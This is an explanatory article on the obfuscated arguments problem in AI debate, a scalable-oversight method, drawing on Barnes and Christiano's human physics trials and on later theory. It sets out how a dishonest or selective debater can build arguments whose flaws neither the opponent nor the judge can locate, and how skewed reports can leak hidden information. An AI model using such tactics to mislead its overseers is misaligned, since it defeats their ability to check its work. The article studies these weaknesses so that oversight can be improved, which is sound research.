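# The obfuscated arguments problem and the limits of refuting one-sided argument

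## Advocates, rivals and judges: how debate is meant to expose a bad argument

The obfuscated arguments problem is a weakness in AI debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. A debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion so that an equally able opponent, despite knowing the conclusion is false, cannot find the faulty step in a reasonable time. The judge then sees a plausible argument and an opponent who can only insist that something in it must be wrong. The AI safety researchers Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after trials in which people debated physics questions and one side defended a wrong answer. Their finding leaves open whether the problem remains if the debater making the argument never lies.

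The *advocate* argues for one answer. The *rival* has similar knowledge and computing power and tries to refute the advocate. The *judge* is a less able person or model who decides which side is right and can check only small claims directly.

Supervision gets hard when work is long and its quality is a matter of judgement. Developers train language models partly on the verdicts of human raters, who compare two sample answers and pick the better one. This is feasible for a short answer but, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, not for a legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so an expert would have to read every passage to produce a single training label. Open-ended research is even harder to supervise. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe an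 AI agent doing quantitative social science, which might calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build its analysis on the most surprising one. The resulting paper could be worthless even if every number in it were correct. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that would let people supervise such work with a modest amount of their own effort.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a second AI system should do most of the checking. Two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and the systems learn by playing against each other many times. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal rests on the claim that in this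 game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical matter to be tested setting by setting.

The model for debate was the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is good. But the novice can have a second copy of AlphaZero answer the move, let the two play to the end, and count the score.

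### One path down an argument tree

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large pull request, a bundle of proposed changes to a program. The coding system is the advocate, a second system reviews the code as its rival, and the judge is a person with no time to read all of it. The reviewer objects that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input, and the coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes what an outside library does in one of those steps. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can then look up the version and decide.

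Set out in full, the coder's case has roughly this shape:

- The change is correct.
  - The other functions in the change work.
  - This function returns the right value on the disputed input.
    - The other steps of the function do what the coder wrote.
    - The library call returns what the coder wrote.
      - The documentation describes that behaviour.
      - The production system runs the documented version.

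This is an *argument tree*, in which subclaims support a claim and may have subclaims of their own. The claims at the bottom that the judge can check directly are *leaves*. *Recursion* means choosing one subclaim and continuing the debate about it alone. Here, three rounds of recursion brought the judge to a single leaf, and the debate never covered the branch about the other functions.

The coder's claim needs every subclaim to hold, so one false leaf is enough to refute it. Accepting the claim takes more trust. If the leaf is true, the judge concludes that the whole change is probably sound, although nobody has checked the rest. The judge can do this because the rival was free to attack any point and had every reason to choose the weakest. Irving and colleagues argue that a single path through the tree of possible points and counterpoints is evidence about the whole tree, provided that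 strong opponents chose the path. If a reviewer picked branches at random, the judge would learn almost nothing about the branches nobody examined.

Debate works less well when a conclusion rests on several weak pieces of evidence, none of them essential, because the rival can refute one piece without refuting the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters should state their confidence in each point, so that the rival could attack a point only by arguing that the stated confidence was too high. They wanted experiments before relying on this.

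Where the scheme fits, it greatly reduces the judge's work. If each claim splits into two, twenty rounds of splitting produce a tree with about a million leaves, and the judge checks one. Irving and colleagues work through the example of counting exactly how many primes there are up to some huge limit. The advocate states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the rival names one that is. The advocate then splits that half in the same way, and so on until the dispute concerns a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then tests that number for primality.

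*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures debate's efficiency by the number of bits the judge must read. In a calculation made up of simple logical steps, the advocate writes down the result of every step, and the rival names one step whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only the rival's pointer to that step, its result and its two inputs, which come to 23 bits for a calculation of about a million steps.

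### What the debaters compute and what the judge reads

Both results rely heavily on the assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Two terms help explain how much this matters. A method is *efficient* if the computation it needs grows moderately with the size of the problem; in complexity theory, this usually means no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A problem is *intractable* if a computer could solve it in principle, but only with more computation than anyone could carry out.

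Counting primes is an example of the second. For numbers of up to *n* binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power *n*/2 steps. With 200 binary digits that is about 10 to the power 30, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps a second some 40,000 years. The judge's task in the prime-counting debate is easy, but the advocate has to know the count, and the rival has to know which half of the range has the wrong count.

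Irving and colleagues offered their main theorem only as an analogy. It covers every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and they did not expect trained systems to reach that far. Barnes and Christiano later spelled out a more modest practical hope. A trained system might hold a compact representation of a problem that would be enormous if written out in steps a person could follow, and in a debate it could unpack just the disputed parts for the judge. After their trials, Barnes and Christiano called this hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only those conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources.

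The judge's attention is also a scarce resource. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, measures it as the number of human judgements a method uses, separately from the debaters' computing. The post gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, unnoticed by the legislators who sponsored and passed them. To trust a law drafted by a language model, people would need expert lawyers to read all of it and look for such phrases.

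Irving and colleagues had already proposed training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people would need to judge only some of the debates. They also worried that in a debate of 100 statements, a person might be able to check any three in a row and still not follow the whole argument.

A judge with unlimited attention could read every leaf without a rival's help, and a rival with unlimited computing power could always find the false leaf, so the judge would have to read only that one. The difficulty arises when attention and computing power are both limited. At one minute per leaf, a person would need about eight working years to check a million-leaf argument, and the judge has no shorter way to check it if the rival cannot say where to look.

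One way to avoid the problem is to do without recursion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved in 2023 that, under certain rules of debate, an honest debater with ordinary computing power can win while the judge checks a fixed number of points, however long the argument. But the advocate must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For some problems that text would be too long for any system to produce, and recursion was supposed to make writing it out unnecessary.

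### Three kinds of advocate

Writers on debate usually call the side with the wrong answer the *dishonest debater*. The label covers quite different kinds of conduct, and debate works better against some than others.

The simplest case is the *liar*, who asserts things it knows to be false. In the pull request, the liar would be a coder that vouches for the library version while knowing that production runs another one. The rival probably knows this too and can steer the debate straight to that leaf. Lies also tend to need further lies. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal a single pixel. A player who calls the cat a dog has to explain away the cat's green eye, perhaps as a blade of grass, and the opponent can then ask why there is no green just above or below it. The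 designers found it "extremely difficult to lie" in this game, but they had only played it informally among people who knew the rules, so the finding is suggestive at best.

The *obfuscating advocate* can argue for a conclusion it knows is false without asserting any step that it disbelieves. Suppose the coder knows, from a failed run of the whole program, that one of a thousand functions contains a bug, but neither it nor the reviewer has a practical way of finding out which. The coder can say of each function that it works. It will be right 999 times and will have good reason to believe each claim, though it knows that the whole change is not correct. The reviewer knows this too but cannot identify the faulty step. Spot checks help the judge little because, as Barnes and Christiano note, a checked step in such an argument is almost always correct, and in an honest argument it is always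 correct. Their debaters could build such arguments deliberately, using a method that works on questions unrelated to software.

Every step in the *selective advocate*'s argument is true, but it chooses those steps because they favour one side. A coder might describe forty tests that the change passed and leave out the one it failed. Recursion can't catch this, because every leaf the judge could reach is true. Barnes and Christiano saw the problem in their trials and called it misleading implications. The rival had to pick one claim to pursue, but each claim was correct and only the combination was misleading. They added a rule that lets the rival dispute the inference itself. Two years earlier, Irving and colleagues had raised a related worry, that many judgements weigh several lines of evidence while a debate follows only one. They proposed that one player summarise the evidence and the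 other challenge any part of the summary. They expected this to work where the considerations simply add up and were unsure about other cases. It also helps only if the rival knows what the summary leaves out and can show it.

"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment with trained systems. Two players saw a handwritten digit that the judge, a small image classifier, could not see. Each named a digit, one of them falsely, and they took turns revealing pixels. Neither could misreport a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. With six pixels revealed in all, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the same classifier recognised only 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. Letting an honest player choose some of the pixels was therefore a fairly good defence against a dishonest player's choices, at least when the judge was a classifier.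 The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to its false digit in advance.

The liar found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, which Irving and colleagues attributed to a rule that players could reveal only pixels with ink on them. The honest player knew which stroke of the 8 was missing but could not show the judge the blank patch where it should have been.

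An advocate can be selective even when its answer is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a form of debate in which the advocate reports a series of probabilities and the rival may challenge any report whose error exceeds a set tolerance. An advocate can therefore skew its reports within that tolerance to convey something about a matter the judge never asked about, and still win with the right answer. Each round gives away very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The analysis is mathematical and measures what a judge could in principle learn from the record of the debate. Holland and colleagues leave open whether a human judge would notice the signal or be swayed by it.

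## How an argument can hide its flaw from both sides

In Barnes and Christiano's method for building an obfuscated argument, an advocate must defend a given answer, whether or not it is true. The advocate picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say. It must also matter enough that, if it is false and the judge lets it stand, the advocate can use it to support the answer. The advocate argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If either assertion is attacked, the advocate defends it by the same method.

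A rival who knows the answer is wrong also knows that either the subclaim is false or the answer does not follow from it. If the subclaim were almost certainly false, the rival would attack it, and if it were almost certainly true, the rival would attack the inference. But if the subclaim has a 50% chance of being true, the rival has no reason to prefer either attack. After many rounds, the advocate is either defending something true or has collected many substantial false claims that it may now assume, which make it easy to defend a false conclusion.

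A coder may know from a failed run that a program has a bug without knowing where it is. The coder can claim that the data are still correct halfway through the program, and that if they are correct at that point, the final output will be correct too. Both claims would be true of a working program, but in this one the bug is equally likely to be in either half. A reviewer who can inspect the data at the halfway point will see which half contains the bug and can find the faulty line by repeating the check within that half, as programmers often do. The coder's argument works only if neither of them can carry out such a check.

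### A worked example in logic

In formal logic, we can count the flaws exactly. The statement "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose the advocate has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Together they would prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false. If A is true, the false one is "A implies F"; otherwise it is A.

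To defend A, the advocate picks another even-odds statement, B. To defend "A implies F", it picks a third, C. The argument then looks like this:

- F
  - Claim 1: A
    - Leaf 1.1: B implies A
    - Leaf 1.2: (B implies A) implies A
  - Claim 2: A implies F
    - Leaf 2.1: C implies (A implies F)
    - Leaf 2.2: (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

Suppose A is true. Leaves 1.1 and 1.2 are then both true, because each is an implication that ends in A. "A implies F" is false. If C is true, leaf 2.1 is false because it leads from a truth to a falsehood, and leaf 2.2 is true because it starts from a falsehood. If C is false, leaf 2.1 is true and leaf 2.2 is false, for the same reasons.

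Now suppose A is false. Then "A implies F" is true, so leaves 2.1 and 2.2 are both true. If B is true, leaf 1.1 is false and leaf 1.2 is true. If B is false, leaf 1.1 is true and leaf 1.2 is false.

| What is the case | Leaf 1.1 | Leaf 1.2 | Leaf 2.1 | Leaf 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
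| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of one in four. Exactly one leaf is false, and each leaf is equally likely to be false.

The advocate defends A by asserting "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". Both claims are true if A is true, and exactly one is false if A is false. However often the advocate repeats the split, a tree that starts from a false claim has only one false leaf. Asserting B and "B implies A" would be simpler, but B would be false half the time even when A was true. About a third of the leaves in a deep tree would then be false, and a few random checks would expose the argument.

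Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 leaves, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being false. The advocate has to write only two claims a round, twenty in all, along the path the debate takes. To reach the false leaf, the rival has to know whether A is true, then whether the next statement on the path is true, and so on through ten statements that the advocate chose because neither side knew whether they were true. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, concludes that the rival can do no better than guess at random. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that expanding the whole tree would expose the flaw, but debaters with limited computing power may be unable to do that.

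The logical version shows where the flaw is, but nobody could run it as a debate. To check leaf 2.1 directly, a judge would have to know whether A and C are true, and the advocate chose them because their truth was hard to determine. A usable version needs statements in ordinary language that break down into leaves a judge can assess. Barnes and Christiano tried to build these for physics questions.

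### The factors of a large number

Factoring provides an example where everyone can be sure that a flaw exists. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest rival runs a primality test, a fast calculation that checks whether a number is prime without finding its factors, and the result is that RSA-2048 is not prime. To show that the test is reliable, the rival offers a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test identifies such numbers correctly.

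The advocate, defending the false answer, picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. It chooses X so that both debaters find the two claims about equally likely. The rival knows at least one is false but can't tell which. The advocate then splits the disputed range again, and the rival faces the same problem. RSA-2048 has only two prime factors, so at most two of the pieces contain one, however many pieces the advocate makes.

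A rival who could always name a range containing a factor could keep halving that range until, after about 2,000 rounds, only a factor was left. Winning the debate by finding the flaw is therefore as hard as factoring RSA-2048. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same strategy with the range cut into many intervals. They note that nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers and that the security of RSA encryption depends on this. The primality test doesn't help, because it shows that a factor exists but not where it is.

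The advocate can also make the same complaint against the rival, saying that it knows there is a mistake in the proof about the primality test but can't tell which step contains it. Each side then accuses the other of an error that neither can locate.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate, because the rival could probably convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Failing to find a mistake is therefore good evidence that the proof is sound, while failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. In a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of an AI safety podcast, Barnes likewise said that the proof about the test would be fairly short and the difference in difficulty fairly obvious. Judges could also learn to reject any argument that requires the other side to solve a notoriously hard problem. The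 constructions that worry Barnes and Christiano are not easy to recognize in these ways. They point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

### What the judge sees

Suppose two debates are each about an argument with 1,024 leaves. In one, the conclusion is true, and a dishonest rival insists that there is a flaw somewhere. In the other, the conclusion is false, one leaf is wrong, and an honest rival makes the same claim.

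| | Honest long argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate's position | A flaw is unlikely enough that the judge should trust the argument | The same |
| Rival's position | There is probably a flaw, but it is too hard to find | The same |
| A leaf that the judge checks | Always correct | Almost always correct |
| Conclusion | True | False |

The judge can see the first two rows and sample the third, but sampling helps very little. An argument with one false leaf among 1,024 will pass a check of 100 random leaves about nine times in ten. A judge who began undecided between an honest argument and one with a single false leaf, and who found no error in 100 leaves, should be only about 53% confident that the argument was honest. The rival can't win on the leaf where the debate ends either, because it can honestly say at most that this leaf is 99.9% likely to be true, while the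 advocate says 100%.

Judges can't solve this problem with a general policy. If they always trust a long argument when nobody has found a flaw, they will accept obfuscated ones, but if they always side with the rival, a dishonest rival can defeat any long argument just by saying that it contains a mistake.

Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would identify obfuscated arguments, but two of the candidates can also appear in honest ones. The first is that the argument does not follow the reasoning by which the debater reached its own belief. An honest debater often has to depart from its own reasoning too, because an expert may rely on intuitions and shortcuts that a layperson would not accept, and must then either justify each shortcut or construct a longer argument without it. The second is that the argument is long and every step has to hold, which can also be true of honest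 arguments for a lay judge.

Someone who knows the subject may still sense that something is wrong with the argument. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A reader of the original post suggested that the rival should open a debate about whether the whole argument is suspect. The reply was that the rival's reasons may be hard to defend in a debate, since the rival may only be able to say that they have solved many problems and feel that this approach makes things messy.

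The evidence that people can produce such arguments at will is fairly thin. Irving and others had already recognised that the best play in a debate might require more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano observed that in debates between people, a dishonest debater can often create this situation with an argument that looks ordinary. Barnes acknowledged in the interview that they had not established this robustly by experiment. They had devised some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could become good at producing them.

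### When the problem arises

The difficulty depends on several conditions holding together:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps is enough to invalidate the argument.
- The argument is too large for anyone to find a flaw by searching at random.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.
- Some honest arguments are just as large and just as easily invalidated.
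- An honest debater with a sound argument can't convince the judge that an opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one.

The last condition matters most to the judge. If the judge had good reason to think that the rival would find any flaw 95 times out of 100, the rival's failure to name one would be strong evidence that the argument was sound, and an honest advocate could rely on it. If the rival would succeed only once in a thousand tries, its failure would be almost no evidence of soundness. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why an honest debater may be unable to show that its argument is of the easily checked sort: the argument may not be of that sort, the debater may not know whether it is, or the debater may know only from an intuition built up over many examples, which it can't convey to the judge.

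How easily a few errors can invalidate an argument depends on its structure. Li and colleagues consider a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the advocate says that exactly 50 papers do so, one bad paper overturns the claim, and the rival has to check all 50. If the advocate says that two-thirds of the papers do so, the claim can be false only if at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly counted as support. In that case, the rival has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a bad paper by checking one of the supposedly supporting papers at random. Several newer debate rules use this difference.

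### How much a judge can settle

Complexity theorists group problems by the resources needed to solve them, and these groups give a rough measure of how much the obfuscated arguments problem limits debate. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to compute. With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, the class known as NP. Each further exchange between two opposing debaters appears to extend the range. If the number of exchanges can grow moderately with the length of the question, debate can settle the questions in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. The main theorem of Irving and colleagues covers this class.

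Barnes and Christiano's team extended this to a larger class by adding *cross-examination*, a rule meant to deal with ambiguity. In one of their physics debates, Barnes told Filan, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air bubble inside it in one part of the argument, and only the ice in another. A judge who saw one part at a time would not notice. Under cross-examination, the system saves a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy does not know which branch the debate has since followed, so it can't tailor its answer. The debater therefore has to keep one consistent story across the entire tree, even though nobody writes the tree out. With this rule, debate reaches *NEXP*, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long, so that twenty more characters in the question could make the proof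 a million times longer.

Both results need debaters with unlimited computing power. The narrower limit that Barnes and Christiano set for debaters with ordinary resources corresponds to the class *MA*, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is clever but untrustworthy, hands over a proof of moderate length. Arthur checks it using a moderate amount of computation and some coin tosses, with only a small chance of being fooled. The class roughly covers what someone could write out in full and a checker could go through. Most theorists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE and NEXP, though nobody has proved it.

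A reader of the post proposed that each debater write out a detailed argument at the start, so that the other could quote contradictory or unsupported passages from it. According to the reply, this would work and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice. But it works only if the argument is short enough to write down, so it does not go beyond MA. When the argument is that short, debate may also be unnecessary, because a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step.

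Li and colleagues have since proved that changing the rules can't entirely solve the problem. They assume, like earlier theoretical work on debate, that debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts on particular questions, with no insight into how people reach them. Any set of rules then needs a minimum number of verdicts to have a reasonable chance of finding a flawed subclaim, and that number depends on how sensitive each step is to errors in its subclaims. If the best available way to break down a problem makes every claim depend on two subclaims that must both be true, the minimum doubles with each level of the tree, as does the number of leaves. So for arguments like the one about F, no protocol can do much better than an exhaustive search unless it uses information beyond these verdicts.

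The loss is serious because experts can't write out much of what they know as an argument for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can justify that confidence to a layperson, step by step, in a reasonable time. An expert's concepts make the reasoning compact, and the expert may trust those concepts mainly because of experience.

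A trained model could have the same difficulty. Barnes described to Filan a model that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout its training. In a debate, the model could claim certain success rates for the rule on the first and second halves of the training data, and invite its opponent to dispute either figure. The debaters could then split the halves into quarters, and so on. But neither debater is likely to remember how the rule performed on each piece of data, so neither can say which figure is wrong. Even an honest model with a good rule would be unable to defend it. Barnes concluded that supervising this kind of knowledge would need a different method.

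### The same difficulty without an opponent

Iterated amplification, a method Christiano developed before debate, also breaks questions down. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones and passes them to copies of a model trained to imitate people doing small tasks. Someone deciding where to go on holiday might ask one copy about flights, another about the climate and a third about travel restrictions, and then combine the answers. Developers train a new model to imitate the person and the copies working together, and this model answers the subquestions in the next round. Each generation therefore approximates the result of working through a larger tree of questions.

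According to a reply to a reader's question under Barnes and Christiano's post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is a breakdown that includes questions the model can't solve. To find out whether RSA-2048 is prime, a person might ask separate copies of the model whether it has a factor in each of a thousand ranges. Each copy could reasonably answer that there probably isn't one, and a person who took those answers at face value would wrongly conclude that the number is prime. Amplification has no advocate who gains from a wrong answer, so the bad breakdown could be a simple mistake. But the supervisor has the same problem as the judge in a debate, because they can't always tell a bad breakdown that led to a wrong answer from a good one that led to a right answer without unpacking the whole tree of questions.

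## Human debaters and reviewers looking for the flaw

The finding came out of trials that a team at OpenAI began in 2019, with people playing both the debaters and the judge. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the purpose of the trials by comparing an AI system to a hired physicist. A physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect ones. A system with superhuman knowledge of physics would have the same incentive if laypeople scored its answers. The team therefore looked for rules under which human experts do best by being honest, hoping that similar rules could later be used to train machines.

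Two people who understood the physics debated in front of a judge who did not. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and pick a side. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

In the first, looser design, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The workers tended to rush, but debates didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour judging. Barnes and colleagues decided that a small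 statistical gain over a baseline was the wrong thing to look for, because if honesty has a built-in advantage, as the theory of debate claims, judges should pick the honest side almost every time.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. The level stays the same because a floating object displaces its own weight of water. The air weighs almost nothing, so the ice melts into just enough water to fill the space the cube took up below the surface.

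The team wanted puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong, and that debaters reliably got right and understood. A question about a slinky caused trouble because videos showed what the spring does, but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why. Other questions caused problems when someone building the dishonest case found that the "wrong" answer was quite reasonable on one reading of the question. The remaining puzzles were therefore favourable to debate, since each had one clear answer that the experts could explain.

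Barnes and Christiano report that workers they hired online judged poorly, partly because of inattention or weak critical reasoning. The researchers therefore wrote a short screening test and accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them careful readers who didn't know the subject. They also added a "question-definer" to stop debates from turning into arguments about wording. This person knew about as much physics as a judge, could not see the debate, and answered questions about what the puzzle meant.

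### A new rule for each trick

In free-text debates, the honest side often could not make its opponent address a specific point. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked one of their own. Many debates ended with each side repeating versions of its most compelling argument.

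Barnes told Filan that a judge with perfect reading comprehension would still have had trouble. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson can't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters usually can. The team tried to prevent evasiveness with *structured debate*, which relies on the debaters' knowledge. In each round, both sides write an argument of two to four claims in no more than 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other side concedes or contests each objection. The next round covers only one contested objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The team told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so catching a debater in a lie would decide the debate.

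Both sides also wrote at the same time. In the early debates, a dishonest debater could control how the problem was broken down, choose a misleading framework, and fill it with claims that were individually true. The honest debater did worse when they could only attack the other side's framework than when they could present their own. A later rule, which lets a debater dispute an opponent's inference, addresses the same weakness more directly.

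Limiting claims to 250 characters created a new problem, because that is seldom enough to define an unfamiliar concept. This is how the meaning of "the iceberg" came to shift. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. The ice does sink lower, but the displacement of ice and air together doesn't increase.

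Barnes and colleagues show the mechanism with a smaller example. A debater falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The supporting argument is:

- There are 5 primes up to 10.
  - There are 3 primes up to 5.
  - There are 2 primes between 5 and 10.

If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the last claim is true, but the argument counts 5 twice and the total does not follow. If it excludes 5, the total follows but the last claim is false. A debater who never says which meaning applies can defend whichever step the opponent attacks.

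Cross-examining a saved copy takes this freedom away. The rival can ask the copy the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge any of the answers. If the answers vary, the rival can point out the contradiction, and if they are consistent, it knows which step fails and pursues it.

A person can't be saved and copied for cross-examination, so the human trials used substitutes. In one, if a debater answered a question about an earlier statement in a way the opponent hadn't expected, the debate returned to that statement and the opponent could change their moves. This depended on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. In another, a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement answered in the debater's place, which gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped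 in practice, but they give no count of debates with and without it.

Dishonest debaters next tried to keep the debate going indefinitely. If the rules pick a debater at random to choose the next point, the dishonest one can return to the same question whenever it gets to choose, and the judge never reaches a claim small enough to assess. Barnes and Christiano introduced *recursion payments*, under which a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose the next point. If neither debater is willing, the debate ends, and if both are, the rules pick one at random. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times and regain the lost score by winning. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument loses score each time without finding a flaw. Barnes told Filan that preventing endless debates mattered because debate would be unusable if a debater could always force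 a draw.

Probabilities allowed a subtler kind of dishonesty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced this rule with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives debaters their best expected score when they report what they believe. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on its opponent when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Over 100 such claims, it gains about 2 points and loses more than 10.

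The debate rules also had to handle claims that depend on each other. An honest debater may know that claims A and B can't both be true without knowing which is false. If it gives each a 50% chance, it seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true. Under the revised rules, it states the chance of B assuming A is true, which here is zero. This lets the debater report its beliefs accurately, but it still doesn't know which claim is false. The payment rule also rewards only a debater who knows where to look for the flaw.

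### What survived the rules

The team had run into a version of the remaining problem by early 2020. Barnes was debating both sides of a puzzle about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was sure that, without friction, they would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one pipe would squirt farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that when no energy is lost, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, which would make its water squirt farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly certain that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't point to the flaw.

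A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, because debate would then depend on a layperson's sense of which of two large arguments is stronger. They expected that to work badly in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano could deliberately build arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying, using the method that picks subclaims of uncertain truth. They published three as trees, about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest answer and a dishonest one. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node should together establish the dishonest answer at that node. In one tree, answering "yes" to two questions should establish that the correct answer to the puzzle is "it speeds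 up".

Such a tree can fail because the answers below a node don't support the one above, or because a dishonest answer is plainly worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the failure except by checking every node, and at each of the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained it. A reader of their post noticed that the honest debater in the ball problem had assigned the same probabilities as somebody who knew only that the conclusion was false, spreading the doubt evenly over the parts. The debater's knowledge of physics had not helped to locate the error.

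For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees of honest arguments, which were also hard to judge. With less than half of each tree expanded, there were already around 30 nodes. The largest disagreement between the two sides at the leaves was roughly 100% against 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

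The bar is so high because of the scoring rule. Suppose an honest advocate says that a leaf is 99.9% likely to be true and the rival says 96%. Under logarithmic scoring, the advocate scores better only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure of the leaf. A lay judge who finds the claim very plausible, say 97% likely, gives the rival the better score. The rival needs to cast only a little doubt on each leaf to suggest that a long argument probably contains an error.

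One honest debater's argument tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes but had reached a leaf in only one branch. According to the accompanying note, the debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one node. To repair the argument, the debater would need to restructure that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and buoyancy in both water and air. So a debater with the right answer may lose because a lay judge can't confidently assess a step that an expert would accept.

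Obfuscated arguments can also cause confusion in free-text debate. Barnes and Christiano found it harder to tell how much they help a dishonest debater there, because without structured rules that debater can already be ambiguous, misread the opponent on purpose or draw attention away from a weak point. The problem became clear only after the rules had removed most of these easier tricks.

Neither account of the project gives a success rate for judges or for the debaters who searched the trees, so they don't show how often an obfuscated argument would defeat a competent rival. A reader asked whether anyone had shown the ball-and-string transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaw, and the reply was "Not systematically". The people who judged the flaws hard to find had mostly worked on the project, and a physicist new to a tree might see the error at once. But the reply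 also suggested that people may not be naturally good at building such arguments and that models might do better, in which case the human trials would understate the problem. The three trees are examples of arguments that a few informed people found hard to refute, and they can't support an estimate of how common such arguments are.

### Errors that somebody planted

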